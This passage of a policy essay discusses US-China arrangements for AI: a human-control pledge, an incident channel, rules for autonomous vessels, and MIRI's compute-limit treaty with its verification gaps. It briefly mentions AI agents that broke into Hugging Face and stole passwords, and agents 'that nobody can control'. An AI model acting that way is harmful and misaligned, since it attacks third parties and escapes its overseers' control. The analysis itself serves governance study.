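| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | Yes | No |
| Humans involved in major military actions (November 2026) | No | No, only Bessent's account on television |

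Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is unwritten. It can still influence the two presidents if they meant it, but their officers have no text to follow, and a later government could deny that the agreement existed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have not decided which operations count as major. Trump and Xi could put the agreement in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they plan to meet again.

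### Whether the dialogue and the channel work

The United States and China have held at least one session of their AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave November 27 as the confirmed date of the next session, but it is unclear whether that session took place. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control.

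It is also unclear whether anyone has used the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. In mid-November, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

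Bessent and He run the dialogue as part of their trade talks, so a trade dispute could interrupt it. Washington tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before the trade truce runs out in January.

In August 2022, China suspended military channels with the United States in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It agreed to restore them only in November 2023. In between, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. One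 easy way to build the habit would be to send a test message every week, whatever the state of relations. Each side would then at least notice if the other stopped answering.

The U.S. and Chinese militaries hold separate talks. Officials met in Washington on November 2–3 and discussed additional channels for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defense ministry described this as the working group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither side mentioned a finished memorandum.

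This division could delay urgent warnings. If an autonomous warship malfunctions, an officer with ten minutes to send a warning shouldn't have to work out whether the Treasury should report an AI incident or the Pentagon should report a military one.

### When two autonomous vessels meet

Suppose two uncrewed patrol vessels, one American and one Chinese, are heading toward each other at night in the South China Sea. They are 2 kilometers apart, each moving at 20 knots, so they will meet in about 97 seconds. The Chinese vessel swerves to get a better look at the American one. The American software misclassifies this as an attempt to ram and jams the Chinese vessel's radar. The Chinese software classifies jamming as the start of an attack and opens fire. Each government has a recording in which the other side seems to have started the fight, and neither knows whether a person on the other side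 gave an order.

Without a hotline, each state might send more vessels to the area, with instructions to shoot sooner. A hotline would be too slow to prevent the first shots, but it could change what happens in the next hour. American officials could call and explain that their software had made a mistake. But they would say the same if they had ordered an attack, so by Fearon's reasoning the other state would learn nothing from their words alone.

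Actions can be more convincing than a denial. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that the jamming was an accident. The Americans then recall their other vessels and hand over their recordings, which a government would do 80% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack. The chance of an accident rises to 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 92%. A bare denial would have left it at 60%.

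A duty to explain would make sharing recordings routine. If both countries had promised to exchange them within a day of any clash, handing them over would not look like an admission of guilt, and refusing would look suspicious. Full recordings could reveal how a vessel's sensors and software work, so the navies would probably share only a few facts, such as each vessel's position and speed and when it used jammers or weapons.

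If the vessels carried agreed markings or signals, each side would also know that nobody was aboard the other's vessels, which can calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed people over the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But an empty vessel is also a more tempting target, because seizing it is far less risky than seizing a ship with sailors aboard. In 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, within sight of the American ship operating it, and returned it five days later.

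### Traffic rules for machines

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with crewed ships. Their warships followed each other closely and staged mock attacks, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments promised that their ships would keep clear of each other, signal their movements and stop simulating attacks. Each navy would tell the other about collisions through naval attachés, and officers would meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

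The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail. Dangerous incidents became less common, although relations between the two countries were also improving. The agreement outlasted the Cold War, probably because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. It could not prevent deliberate collisions, such as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in 1988 in part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed.

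*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous military systems, and suggests marking such systems and keeping them out of certain areas. The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they wrote in 2014 and 2015 with human crews in mind. At a meeting in Shanghai on November 18–20, their officers reviewed how both sides had followed these rules (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks*, 2026). The same meetings could produce rules for autonomous vessels.

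Those rules would have to be more exact than the old ones. The 1972 agreement required a ship watching another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but gave no distance. A captain could judge what that meant in rough weather, but software needs a number or a tested procedure. In the example, the rule might be that two vessels within a kilometer of each other both slow down and turn right, and that neither uses jammers or weapons radar. The American vessel would then have a set response to the Chinese one's approach and would not have to guess its intentions.

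The turning rule would enforce itself, since a vessel that turned the wrong way could sink itself, but a navy that wanted close-up photographs would gain by ignoring the distance rule. If a vessel always gave way at one kilometer, someone could also use a few cheap boats to herd it out of an area. To prevent this, the rule could let a vessel call for a human decision after giving way several times. Officers could also complain about herding at the yearly meetings, before anyone decided to answer it with force.

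A break-in to a computer network leaves even less evidence of what anyone intended. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warns that countries could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from an American data center. American officials could use the incident channel to name the company responsible, list the passwords its agents had stolen and promise to shut the agents down by a set time. The bank could check the list against its own records. But the officials would know only what the company had told them, and they might hear about the attack from China first.

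### A halt that inspectors could check

Warnings and traffic rules leave each country free to build whatever AI it likes, but the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. The limits are set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit with two public models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing AI while development toward superintelligence stopped, possibly for decades.

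The United States and China would lead the agreement, attract other countries with security guarantees and access to computing power and, if necessary, pressure them with sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the two countries alone would probably fail within a couple of years, when a developer in another country caught up.

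To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips could later reduce the need for inspections.

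If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a group of 16 would take two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. One unmonitored group is therefore not much of a threat. But 100 groups, costing about $50 million in total, could reach the upper limit in two weeks if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between sites would delay this.

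Chips that governments never find are a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips under its own plan. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the untraced 1.5% would equal 150,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours. A state that hid that many could easily break the limit, but building superintelligence would be much harder. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

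Each way of checking has gaps:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many new chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centers | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspectors inside a data center | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one | Undeclared sites |
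| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects | Projects whose staff keep quiet |

Even inspectors standing next to the chips may find it hard to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and trains it on the results, which means that much of the computing goes into running the model, as it does in ordinary use. Using a model to search for better algorithms also looks like ordinary use, though it could bring superintelligence closer without any forbidden training.

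Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research too. This ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on training, because a few people can work out a better method without a large data center. Better methods would also weaken the limit. If each year's improvements halved the computing power needed to train a given model, then after five years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would take 32 times as much today.

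Scher and colleagues believed their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. AI now does more of the work of building new AI systems, so the proposal is probably less effective than when they made it. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist.

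Trump has ruled out slowing down, and China's Global Times criticized even Amodei's milder pacing plan, which would keep advanced chips from China. Beijing might object less to MIRI's plan because it gives China an equal role in running the agreement, but that would also make it harder to win support in Washington. Chinese officials do worry about the danger. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the Indian news site ThePrint that they had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Inspections that also covered American companies would address that concern.

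### Checking that a human is in control

A state's promise that humans will make its important military decisions is hard for rivals to verify, because they have nothing to count as they do with chips. The same drone may wait for an officer's approval or attack on its own, depending on a setting that its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Control also depends on how people work. If a system requires approval for every target but recommends 300 an hour to one officer, the officer has 12 seconds to consider each and might approve them all.

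Both militaries have reasons to want faster decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act before its adversaries can. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The United States plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command could still keep the promise as Bessent described it, because a general who sends a thousand drones into battle has taken part in the decision, even if the drones then choose their own targets. The promise also would not prevent the clash between the two patrol vessels, because nobody had decided to launch a major operation.

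Whether a government keeps a promise of human control will depend on what it could gain by breaking it. Most leaders would want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, even if a rival handed that decision to a machine. The 2024 commitment is therefore fairly easy to keep, except perhaps for a country that expects a first strike to kill its leaders. But when a missile is seconds from a ship, waiting for an officer could mean losing the ship. Navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a promise of human control is unlikely to make them give those up.

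Governments could give each other some evidence of human control without revealing their software. They could require two officers to approve each attack, using a device separate from the targeting computer, and invite foreign observers to exercises in which the officers sometimes refuse. They could also keep sealed records of who approved what, and open them if something went wrong. This evidence would cover only peacetime, and a government could switch to faster settings once a war began. It is much weaker than the evidence inspectors can gather about chips. But governments can perhaps accept weaker evidence about human control, because secretly changing the settings would give a country an advantage in one battle, whereas a secret training project might give it a lasting lead.

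### Bringing in other countries

Two proposals from November 2026 would extend the talks beyond the United States and China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

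China is more likely than the United States to support a UN framework. Yeni Şafak reports that China's Foreign Ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Burnham's plan may be easier for Washington to accept if it remains a set of principles. Even if it does, the G20 could still agree on a standard form for reporting AI incidents. With such a form, if an American and a Chinese vessel clashed near Japan, the Japanese government would get the same explanation as the American and Chinese governments.
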